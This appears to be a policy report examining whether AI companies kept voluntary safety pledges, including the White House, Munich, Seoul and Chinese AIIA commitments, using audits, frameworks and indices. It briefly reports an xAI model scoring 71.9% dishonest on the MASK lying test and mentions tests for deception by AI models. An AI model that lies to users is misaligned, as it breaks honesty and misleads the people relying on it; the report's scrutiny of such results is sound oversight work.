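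Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, usage policies and model cards (short documents on a model's uses and limits). They ignored leaks, news reports and other people's tests. They searched by hand, then used the AI search engine Perplexity to look for anything they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. Two of the four researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. All four then discussed the other 117 until they agreed.

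In-house red-teaming shows how the scoring worked. According to the criteria in the full version of the paper, a company earned the point if it distinguished its internal tests from external ones and if the internal tests covered at least misuse, societal risks and national security. Microsoft passed because it has a dedicated red team for AI. Salesforce had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but Wang and colleagues gave it a zero because it didn't say whether the exercises covered those three areas. They may have, since a zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence.

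Each company's score is the percentage of 30 possible points it earned. OpenAI earned 25 points, or 83.3%. It missed points for detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, reporting appropriate uses, empowering a trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%. It earned them for describing what its models could do, publishing safety research, publishing privacy research, and joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to that consortium.

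### What the companies scored

Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%) scored closest to OpenAI. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and no other company scored above IBM's 53%.

Wang and colleagues give the average score as 54% in the published paper's abstract, 53.3% in its results, and 52% in the abstract on the journal's website. The individual scores add up to 256 out of 480, so 53.3% is the correct average.

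| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies on zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Sharing information about dangers | 4 | 53% | None |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | None |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | None |
| AI for society's large problems | 3 | 35% | 5 |

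Companies did worst on the security of model weights. The highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, earned only two of the three points, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats. The average score is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results because Palantir is scored differently in each. Wang and colleagues judged that Palantir was not a frontier developer and gave it all three points by default, but the 17% average and the count of 11 companies with zero points are calculated as if it had earned none.

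Default points also explain much of the 92% average for watermarks. Half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, so they got full marks by default. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, and only Apple scored zero. Seven of Palantir's 14 points in the grid of scores were for things that didn't apply to it. Leaving out the default points for watermarks and for Palantir's model weights lowers the overall average from 53% to just under 50%.

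The six highest scorers were the six companies that belonged at the time to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

These two results are nearly the same finding, because six of the seven July signatories were Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Members also gained points directly from their membership, which Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members narrows only from 34 percentage points to about 30.

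Wang and colleagues suspect that the business practices of the companies that signed in July fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap between them and later signatories reflects differences between the companies more than any effect of signing.

### Silence and failure

A company might protect its model weights extremely well but say nothing about it, since describing the defences could help a thief. Under the study's rules, it would score zero, the same as a company that left its weights on an unprotected server.

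Wang and colleagues admit this but argue that it's fair to judge the companies on what they publish, because they made their promises in public and say they support transparency. They add that counting only a company's own disclosures lets it control its score. On security, they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably reveal that much without making theft any easier. This last argument is convincing, but it shows only that companies could have disclosed more, not that they had failed to protect their weights.

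Hidden work scores low in a study of public documents whether or not companies do it. The low scores for weight security are therefore only weak support for the prediction that companies keep cheap, visible promises more often than expensive, hidden ones.

The public reports are a better test because the companies had promised to disclose this information, so leaving it out broke the promise. All 16 described what their models could do, and 15 listed inappropriate uses. Only five published safety evaluations that met the criteria, and only five published the results of adversarial tests. Companies mostly published the parts that help to sell a product. Some of those that fell short had still published something. Nvidia, for instance, reported safety tests, but none on chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, the kind of severe risk the criteria required tests for.

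Rewards for reporting flaws should be another good test, because a company that wants outsiders to look for flaws has to advertise the reward. Wang and colleagues were surprised that eight companies scored zero. But their scoring was also stricter than the White House pledge, which lets a company either create a new reward scheme or add AI systems to an existing one. They scored these options separately, so Google, which had added AI to its existing scheme, got one point out of two for doing what it promised. If either option counts as full compliance, the average score rises from 34% to 50%.

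Reviewers can disagree about what a company has done. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a Transformer news article, was published a year after the first companies signed. It quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. As one example of a shortfall, the article said that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, however, gave OpenAI both points, on the grounds that the scheme did include model issues.

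The standards also vary from company to company within the study. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM had hired an outside firm to test its model but didn't get the point because it didn't explain how the tests worked. Google earned the point for reporting limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report, while OpenAI missed it because its account of o1's problems wasn't comprehensive enough. The broad ranking holds despite judgements like these, but small gaps, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, are meaningless.

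Some promises did not fit some signatories well, which also affected the scores. Scale AI, which mainly supplies data and testing to other developers, got a zero for weight security, while Palantir got full marks by default. Meta also got a zero, although the commitment concerns unreleased weights and Meta publishes its flagship's weights. Wang and colleagues also scored each company's flagship without checking whether it was powerful enough to fall within the pledge's scope. They treated Phi-4 as Microsoft's flagship, although it is a small model that was not intended to advance the state of the art.

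### No before and no control group

The study cannot show whether the pledge had any effect. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, at the end of 2024. They have no scores for the same companies in June 2023, just before the first ones signed, or for developers that never signed the White House pledge, such as Mistral and xAI.

Some of the evidence is also older than the pledge. The Perplexity searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, and a few points are based on even older documents. Salesforce got its point for protecting children from a task force described in a 2019 source. Meta got its point for helping with society's large problems from a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University, documented in 2022. Both companies were doing what the pledge called for, but the pledge can't have been the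 reason they started.

The low scores also don't prove that the pledge had no effect. A company that went from two points to eleven because it signed would have improved a lot and still scored only 37%.

Wang and colleagues draw three lessons for whoever writes the next pledge:

1. Say exactly what the goal is and what evidence would show that a company had reached it. Nobody can tell how much a company must do to "protect children". Meta earned that point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.
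2. Fit the promises to the company, or at least to its role in the industry. A separate White House pledge in 2024, on sexual images made or shared without consent, gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platform.
3. Make it possible for the public to check, for example with a follow-up report from each company.

A company's report on its own commitments won't help much if the company grades itself generously. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing documents about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected this claim because they were looking for information that wasn't already public. They preferred a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each, though they didn't treat the page as proof that Anthropic had met them.

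### The Munich election accord

Twenty technology companies promised at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024 to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, and the number of signatories later rose to 27.

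*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) is narrower than the White House pledge. It covers realistic AI-generated audio, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials say or do, or that mislead people about how to vote. It excludes models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The companies made eight commitments "through 2024": to develop tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, try to detect deceptive content, respond to it, share methods with each other, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts, and support public education.

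Many of the Munich accord's commitments are loosely worded. Companies are "seeking to" detect fakes and "working toward" labels "as appropriate". But the accord also included a general promise of transparency, while the White House pledge promised it only for reports on new models. Saying nothing about its work was therefore harder for a Munich signatory to justify.

Three months later, policymakers and researchers were warning that they hadn't seen enough concrete action, according to CyberScoop. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published a year after the signing by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, is the fullest review. It covers three occasions when the companies could have reported what they had done. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner wrote to ask them, and 85% gave at least some information. In September they could send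 progress updates for publication on the accord's website, and fewer than half did. In December the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 companies, and 12 replied.

Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Reporting companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average.

The answers varied a lot in quality. Google told Warner about its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't describe what they did. Stability AI cited its membership in an industry group.

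The Brennan Center wrote to companies that had signed both the White House pledge and the Munich accord, asking them to report on each numbered promise, and published the replies. Ellen Schrantz (2025) of Amazon sent four paragraphs on data encryption, security certificates, red-teaming and watermarks, and never mentioned elections. Google went through the White House commitments one by one, but some of its evidence was weak because it only showed that Google had signed other pledges. It listed signing the Seoul pledge under sharing information and signing the Munich accord under watermarks.

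Amazon's letter also shows how much a score can depend on whether anyone asks the company. Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence that outsiders red-teamed Amazon's models, so they gave it a zero. In the letter, written four weeks after their cut-off date, Schrantz said Amazon had worked with other companies to develop tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and other dangers. That might not have earned the point, since helping to develop a test isn't the same as running it, but it is more than the zero suggests.

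The Brennan Center trusted companies' claims more than Wang and colleagues did. For *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it accepted the claims as true and didn't try to verify them, as it explains in an appendix. It rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, and left out those that didn't apply to a company. The chip designer Arm, for example, didn't need a policy on deceptive posts. The final table used each company's best rating from the three occasions. Even so, many ratings were only "partly met" because the companies gave too little detail.

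A "not met" rating doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its commitment. Companies received 65.5% of these ratings for sending no report and the rest for leaving a commitment out of a report they did send. A company that ignored a think tank's letter may still have been removing fake videos, and may have published its policy on them. If it did publish the policy, it kept the accord's promise of transparency, which doesn't require companies to answer letters. A company with a good communications department, on the other hand, could get good ratings by describing things it barely did.

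The Brennan Center concluded that many signatories had gained goodwill by signing but hadn't accounted for what they did afterwards, and that outsiders often couldn't verify even the better reports. It called voluntary commitments useful but no substitute for enforceable regulation. For future accords, it recommended clear reporting rules and independent audits. Signatories would pay for the audits through a common fund, and a board of outside experts would supervise the auditors. Wang and colleagues also want public verification, but the Brennan Center's plan goes further because auditors could examine more than what a company chooses to publish.

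The review also doesn't show whether the accord protected any elections. The Brennan Center reports no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. The accord may have helped, or the fakes may have been less persuasive than people feared. The promises expired at the end of that year. Just Security, a law and policy site, later called them an admirable start that lacked concrete benchmarks.

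### Later audits

More recent audits have improved on parts of the method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which belongs to the series that inspired Wang and colleagues' approach, covers 13 companies and 100 indicators. Its two scorers agreed 89% of the time, against 76% in the White House study. The team also sent every company its draft scores and gave it a week to respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for 19 of the 100 indicators. Wang and colleagues describe no such step. If the companies they scored had as much to add, a chance to respond would probably have changed some of the zeros.

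Asking companies doesn't solve the problem of promises that look good on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that taking documents at face value can underrate a company that works carefully but writes little, and overrate one that makes detailed promises but doesn't keep them. Because the errors run in both directions, adding a few points to everyone's score can't fix them. *Silent Updates* (2026), another study of public disclosure, likewise treats a low score as missing evidence, not proof of misconduct.

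*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the design of the White House and Seoul pledges, along with companies' own safety policies, and finds that it mostly fails because the companies define safety, judge their own performance and revise their promises alone. The criticism is fair, but it isn't evidence of what any signatory did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' conduct, but against its own criteria rather than the White House commitments.

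Nobody appears to have rescored the White House signatories on the original 30 indicators. Doing so wouldn't be especially hard, because Wang and colleagues released their scores, sources and search scripts. They stopped collecting evidence three weeks before the administration that had gathered the pledges left office. If companies kept their promises mainly because that administration was watching, rescoring them should show that some have since stopped.

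## Whether Seoul signatories published safety frameworks

Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul pledge, 12 have published a safety framework. Three had one before the pledge, and seven published theirs within weeks of the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. The White House commitments had no deadline, so the same before-and-after comparison isn't possible for them.

### Counting the frameworks

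The figure of 12 comes from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR counts a signatory that has published its own document, even a draft, on how it will evaluate and manage severe risks. METR isn't a disinterested party, because it helped Anthropic develop the first such policy and then published a broader proposal for others (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). But anyone can check the list against the companies' websites.

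METR puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both as having kept the promise would raise the total to 14 of the 20 signatories. Zhang and colleagues instead count both among the eight that broke it. Excluding IBM seems right, since the companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks", but the case for excluding Samsung is less clear.

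| First published | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver | 2 |
| Early 2025, around the Paris deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (draft) | 7 |
| Something other than a severe-risk framework | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

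Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year. Google published its own in May 2024, days before the pledge, so the coming summit may have prompted it to publish sooner. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post written when the pledge came out, said these three companies were generally thought to have safety plans and others were not.

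According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already included all 12, so the seven new ones must have come out in the first three months of the year. Cohere's file name includes February 2025, and Amazon's seems to record last edits on 7 February and on 9 February, the day before the summit opened.

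The six companies with no framework have given the public little explanation. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the pledge only three days before the deadline and could fairly have asked for more time, but METR had still found no framework from either in December. Inflection has not published one either, although when the UK government announced the pledge, its co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the French summit. The pledge covers only frontier models, so a company that had fallen behind could argue that it had none to write about. Naver published a framework even though it could have made the same argument.

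Sixteen signatories remain after excluding the three companies that already had a framework and Magic, which published its own months before it joined. Eight of those 16 published a framework.

### xAI's late framework

xAI is the hardest case to classify. It published a draft in February 2025, which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes as mostly placeholders. The company gave itself until 10 May to finish it and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. (The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit for which Gallagher writes, had noticed the lapse.) In July the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) was still urging xAI to improve its "current draft safety framework". That month the company released a new flagship model, according to Nolan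 (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) finally appeared on 20 August, six months after the Paris summit and more than three months after the company's own deadline. METR's list makes xAI look as punctual as Microsoft, because METR accepted the draft.

xAI's finished framework was fuller than its draft. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, notes that xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that would call for extra safeguards. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's threshold for hacking.

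xAI replaced them with limits on how its models behave. To be released, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. One week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% for dishonesty. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

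xAI has rewritten the document at least twice since. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, includes a statement that it complies with California's new transparency law, which took effect two days later. xAI (2026) replaced that version at the end of June. The Seoul pledge got a draft out of the company more or less on time, but by the end of 2025 xAI was writing for a regulator.

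### How much the pledge contributed

The publication dates are the best evidence that the pledge had an effect. The seven companies that published in early 2025 include a chip designer, a social media company and an Emirati technology group, and the Paris summit was the only deadline they clearly shared. METR's list then stopped growing, with the same 12 companies in December 2025 as in March. If companies had been gradually becoming more open anyway, a few more should have published frameworks in between.

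The main rival explanation is regulation. During the winter of 2024 to 2025, the European Union was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to give regulators a safety framework. Any company that sold models in Europe had reason to prepare for it, but the EU didn't finish the code until July 2025. California's governor signed that state's law in September 2025, too late to explain anything that happened in February. Both explain the later revisions much better, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to the approaching American and European deadlines.

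The laws would have required a big American developer to publish a framework by 1 January 2026 anyway, so for such a company the pledge brought publication forward by about 11 months at most. But the laws might have looked different without the pledge. Gallagher argues that legislators in California, New York and Brussels built their rules around the frameworks because working with the industry's existing approach was the only way to get anything passed.

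Companies may also have copied each other. Once Meta and Microsoft had frameworks, Amazon would have looked odd without one. This copying would still be an effect of the pledge if the deadline started it, but the pledge's effect on each company would be hard to isolate.

Nearly all leading Western developers signed, so there are few similar non-signatories to compare them with. China has some, and the comparison there suggests that signing made no difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists Alibaba and DeepSeek as having neither signed nor published a framework, but the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) haven't published one either. The nearest Chinese equivalent, described by Zhang and colleagues, is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit that hadn't signed, released with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as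 early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and its drafters meant it as a model for developers to adopt.

The pledge therefore probably caused some companies to publish, or at least to publish sooner. It may have had this effect on Naver and the seven companies that met or nearly met the Paris deadline. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it could have affected only later revisions, and there have been many. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy was on its ninth version, numbered 3.4, by mid-2026.

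This broadly fits the prediction that companies keep promises that are easy to carry out and visible to others. But the support is weaker than one might have expected, since eight of the 20 signatories did not publish a framework as promised. Writing a document is about as easy as a safety promise gets, and everyone could see who was late.

### What the frameworks contain

A published framework can leave out most of what the signatories agreed to include, such as the risk thresholds and the promise to stop. METR updated its comparison of the 12 documents in December 2025. The table below compares some of the updated counts with those from March.

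| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Missing in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Security of model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
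| Some form of accountability | 10 | 12 | None |

Only six companies have both thresholds and the two kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So on METR's reading, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published a document with the core of what they promised in Seoul. (Some have since weakened their promises to pause.)

METR's reading is also generous, because it records whether an element is present, not whether it is any good. The passages it quotes vary widely. Microsoft says that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can. G42 and Meta make similar promises. But METR also credits Nvidia for a sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and Naver for conceding that "in theory" there may be systems it shouldn't deploy.

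Under OpenAI's halting condition, as METR quotes it, an internal safety group can find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Google will consider a model's risk acceptable if, for instance, its security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. Every company could meet that test even if security were poor across the industry. In an earlier version of its framework, published the week before the Paris summit, Google also said its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

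xAI's entries show how much the counts depend on judgement. METR counts the company as having capability thresholds, while SaferAI holds that xAI took them out. Both are defensible, because the framework has numerical limits but they measure whether a model refuses or lies, not what it is able to do. Some of the increases between March and December also come from METR changing its mind. It added Nvidia to the companies with a condition for halting development, although its own list shows no update to Nvidia's document.

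The Midas Project applied a stricter standard in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which covers the original 16 signatories. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten had not fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta, which had published a framework. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group considered the thresholds in even the better documents vague and incomplete. The grades are one campaigning organisation's opinion, but the complaint about vague thresholds recurs in every close reading of the frameworks.

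SaferAI's study is the most detailed of these. SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

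Those scores sound worse than they are, because SaferAI chose a benchmark that no AI company was expected to meet yet. A better comparison is the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, which is three times the typical score. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third, so that ranking deserves some caution.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to promise to keep risks below a "severe" or "acceptable" level without saying how they would measure it. Yet the Seoul signatories had agreed that "it should be possible to assess" whether a model had breached a threshold. If a company doesn't define its threshold clearly, no one can really show that it broke its promise to stop there.

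Outside checks are rarer still. METR finds some form of accountability in all 12 documents, but it counts stated intentions and internal oversight. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (May 2025) named two companies, Anthropic and G42, that had committed to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their own frameworks. In SaferAI's study, seven of the 12 scored zero even for internal audit. As with the chemical industry's certificates, audits probably won't help much while the standards stay this loose.

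### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, examines companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public, and a 35-question survey of the companies filled some of the gaps.

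Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety frameworks | Seoul pledge | Answered the survey |
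|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Signed, published | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Signed, published | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Signed, published | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Signed, published | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- | Signed, not published | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | Not signed | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Signed, published | No |
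| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | Not signed | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Signed, not published | No |

(One passage of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its tables give a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The score falls just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.)

Signing the Seoul pledge without publishing a framework seems to have made almost no difference to a company's grade for safety frameworks. Z.ai signed and Alibaba didn't, but they got the same grade, as did Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which didn't. Mistral also signed the European code, so it may have a framework that the public can't see. The five companies that published frameworks got better grades in this domain, as one would expect, since the reviewers were grading those documents. Publication is a weaker guide to a company's other grades. xAI has a framework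 but came seventh overall, behind two Chinese companies that have none.

One of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index records whether a company signed the Seoul pledge, whether it published a framework, and how far it has implemented that framework. The index rates Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. These ratings depend heavily on what the companies tell the institute, and some have changed between editions. An earlier edition listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented, though METR had never found one. It also rated xAI's as substantially implemented, citing the company's survey response. The 2026 edition reversed Z.ai's rating and lowered xAI's.

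The index's main finding about frameworks is that they have "weak teeth". Anthropic got credit for precise definitions, a named officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews. The reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule the internal safety group, and Google DeepMind for leaving it unclear who could block a release. Meta's board has no specified power over deployment. xAI's framework names nobody with authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, which in the institute's view makes the thresholds effectively non-binding. The decision rule would predict this pattern, because a company gets most of the credit for a framework when it publishes one, and letting somebody delay a product costs money each time they do it.

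The grades are expert judgements, and the institute gave the reviewers no fixed weights for the indicators, so another panel could have graded the same evidence differently. The institute is also an advocacy group that chose the questions and the experts, some of whom run their own campaigns. Companies earn credit on two of the indicators for doing things the institute wants, namely answering its survey and endorsing an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence.

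The assessment couldn't verify companies' answers, and it assumed that official reports were truthful. Missing answers may matter more. The four companies that ignored the survey also had the four lowest scores. Perhaps careless companies don't answer surveys, or perhaps reviewers give low grades when they have little to read. Z.ai answered the survey and scored a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba, which didn't.

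## What Chinese signatories disclosed and what outside tests show

The AIIA pledge has no deadline, but CAICT, the think tank that drafted it, soon asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying it out, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in safety tests. Concordia AI reports that CAICT also pointed them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. This reporting is close to the follow-up that Wang and colleagues recommend for Western pledges, except that the companies reported to CAICT and the public got only a summary.

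### Eighteen companies and 43 practices

The summary appeared in July 2025 on a website launched by CAICT and AIIA. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the site listed 22 signatories: the original 17 plus Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. The five new signatories mostly sell phones, network equipment or cybersecurity, and none is a leading developer of large models. The site also briefly described 43 common practices for keeping the six commitments.

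CAICT says in its report on AI safety governance that 18 companies made disclosures, but it doesn't name them. The disclosures cover how the companies organise their safety teams, manage risks, set safety baselines, red-team their models and respond to emergencies.

Concordia AI judged the descriptions relatively generic and found little in them about individual companies' practices. If each of the 18 companies had described one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108 entries. There were fewer, so either many companies skipped some commitments or CAICT merged their answers. A reader can learn that some signatories have red teams, but not whether Baidu has one or how many people work in it. The safety baselines would be the most useful part if companies gave theirs as numbers.

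CAICT's report gives a better idea of what companies do because it names some of them, though it doesn't present these examples as evidence that they kept the pledge. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI safety risks. Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety. iFlytek audits the code of its model-training platform and tries to break into it to find flaws such as unauthorised access. A Tencent laboratory built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for vulnerabilities. Ant Group put filters around a financial assistant to identify customers' intent and keep the assistant's answers within set limits.

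These are plausible ways to keep the promises on safety teams, infrastructure and testing, but CAICT offers little evidence of how well any of them work. It doesn't say, for instance, how many flaws iFlytek found or whether Alibaba's safety body has ever delayed a product. One of the few results it reports is that a deepfake detector from Ant's technology arm was more than 98% accurate on several test datasets.

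CAICT also thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all of which signed the pledge, for their help with the report. The report may still be accurate, but their help makes it more like the industry's description of itself than an audit.

The report discusses the industry's general problems more openly. It says that in large companies, one business unit is usually responsible for AI safety and struggles to coordinate the research, IT and legal departments. A signatory could therefore have a safety team with a named head, as it promised, but the team might still be unable to delay a launch. It is also hard for outsiders to tell when a company first created a safety team. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, whose cloud arm had signed the pledge almost two years earlier. The department may have replaced or enlarged an older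 team.

Most of the Chinese companies' work described in the report concerns content, data, code or ordinary business risks. CAICT's examples of tests for deception by AI models come from Western organisations such as Anthropic and Apollo Research, and its example of a company deciding how much frontier risk to accept is OpenAI. We would expect these choices if the signatories had told CAICT little about these subjects, though it may have wanted to introduce Chinese readers to foreign methods.

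CAICT also does not say that it checked the disclosures. It describes verification as future work, in which trials and outside testers could ensure that what companies disclose is true and effective. In July 2025, it had similarly promised to work with the signatories through disclosure and testing.

Even so, 82% of signatories (18 of 22) reported, which is a good result for a voluntary request. Companies seem more willing to answer people with power over them, and CAICT belongs to the ministry that oversees much of the signatories' industry. Signatories of the Munich election accord were likewise more responsive to a US senator than to the Brennan Center. This fits the prediction that companies follow through when officials keep watching, though sending a report to an official is much easier than making a model safer.

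### Whether DeepSeek dropped out

AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If DeepSeek had abandoned the pledge within months of becoming China's most famous AI company, that would be strong evidence against the pledge. A reader replied that the article was misleading because there had been no second signing and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the first pledge.

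The reply is right about the signing. The "second round" was a revised text released at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to its announcement, CAICT launched the text with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank. The announcement mentions no company signing, so DeepSeek was absent only in the same way as Alibaba and Tencent. The website may have caused the confusion, since it added five signatories to the original pledge at about the same time.

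The revised text is written as a set of promises, so it isn't quite right to describe it as a plan for future work, as the reader also did.

There is less evidence that DeepSeek reported on the first pledge. The reply cites the CAICT website, but CAICT's report gives only the number of companies that reported, 18. If all 18 were signatories, at least one joined later, because only 17 companies signed originally. Between 13 and 17 of the original signatories therefore reported. DeepSeek may not have been among them, though nothing in CAICT's account suggests that it was missing. Most likely, DeepSeek signed in December 2024, as Singer also reports, never withdrew, and probably sent CAICT something.

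DeepSeek has been less open with foreigners. It didn't answer the Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey in 2025 or 2026, whereas Zhipu answered both times. But *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) also shows no response from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, so ignoring the survey wasn't limited to Chinese companies or to careless ones.

### Newer pledges on AI agents

Thirteen Chinese companies signed another set of AIIA commitments in early February 2026, on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. An agent called OpenClaw was spreading quickly in China at the time, and within weeks several government agencies had warned about its security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* says that AIIA responded by focusing on the cloud companies that host such agents, collecting good practices from them and running security tests.

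AIIA handled the first pledge in much the same way, collecting signatures and then company practices, but testing came sooner this time. If AIIA published the test results by company, outsiders could compare the 13 signatories with other companies that offer agents.

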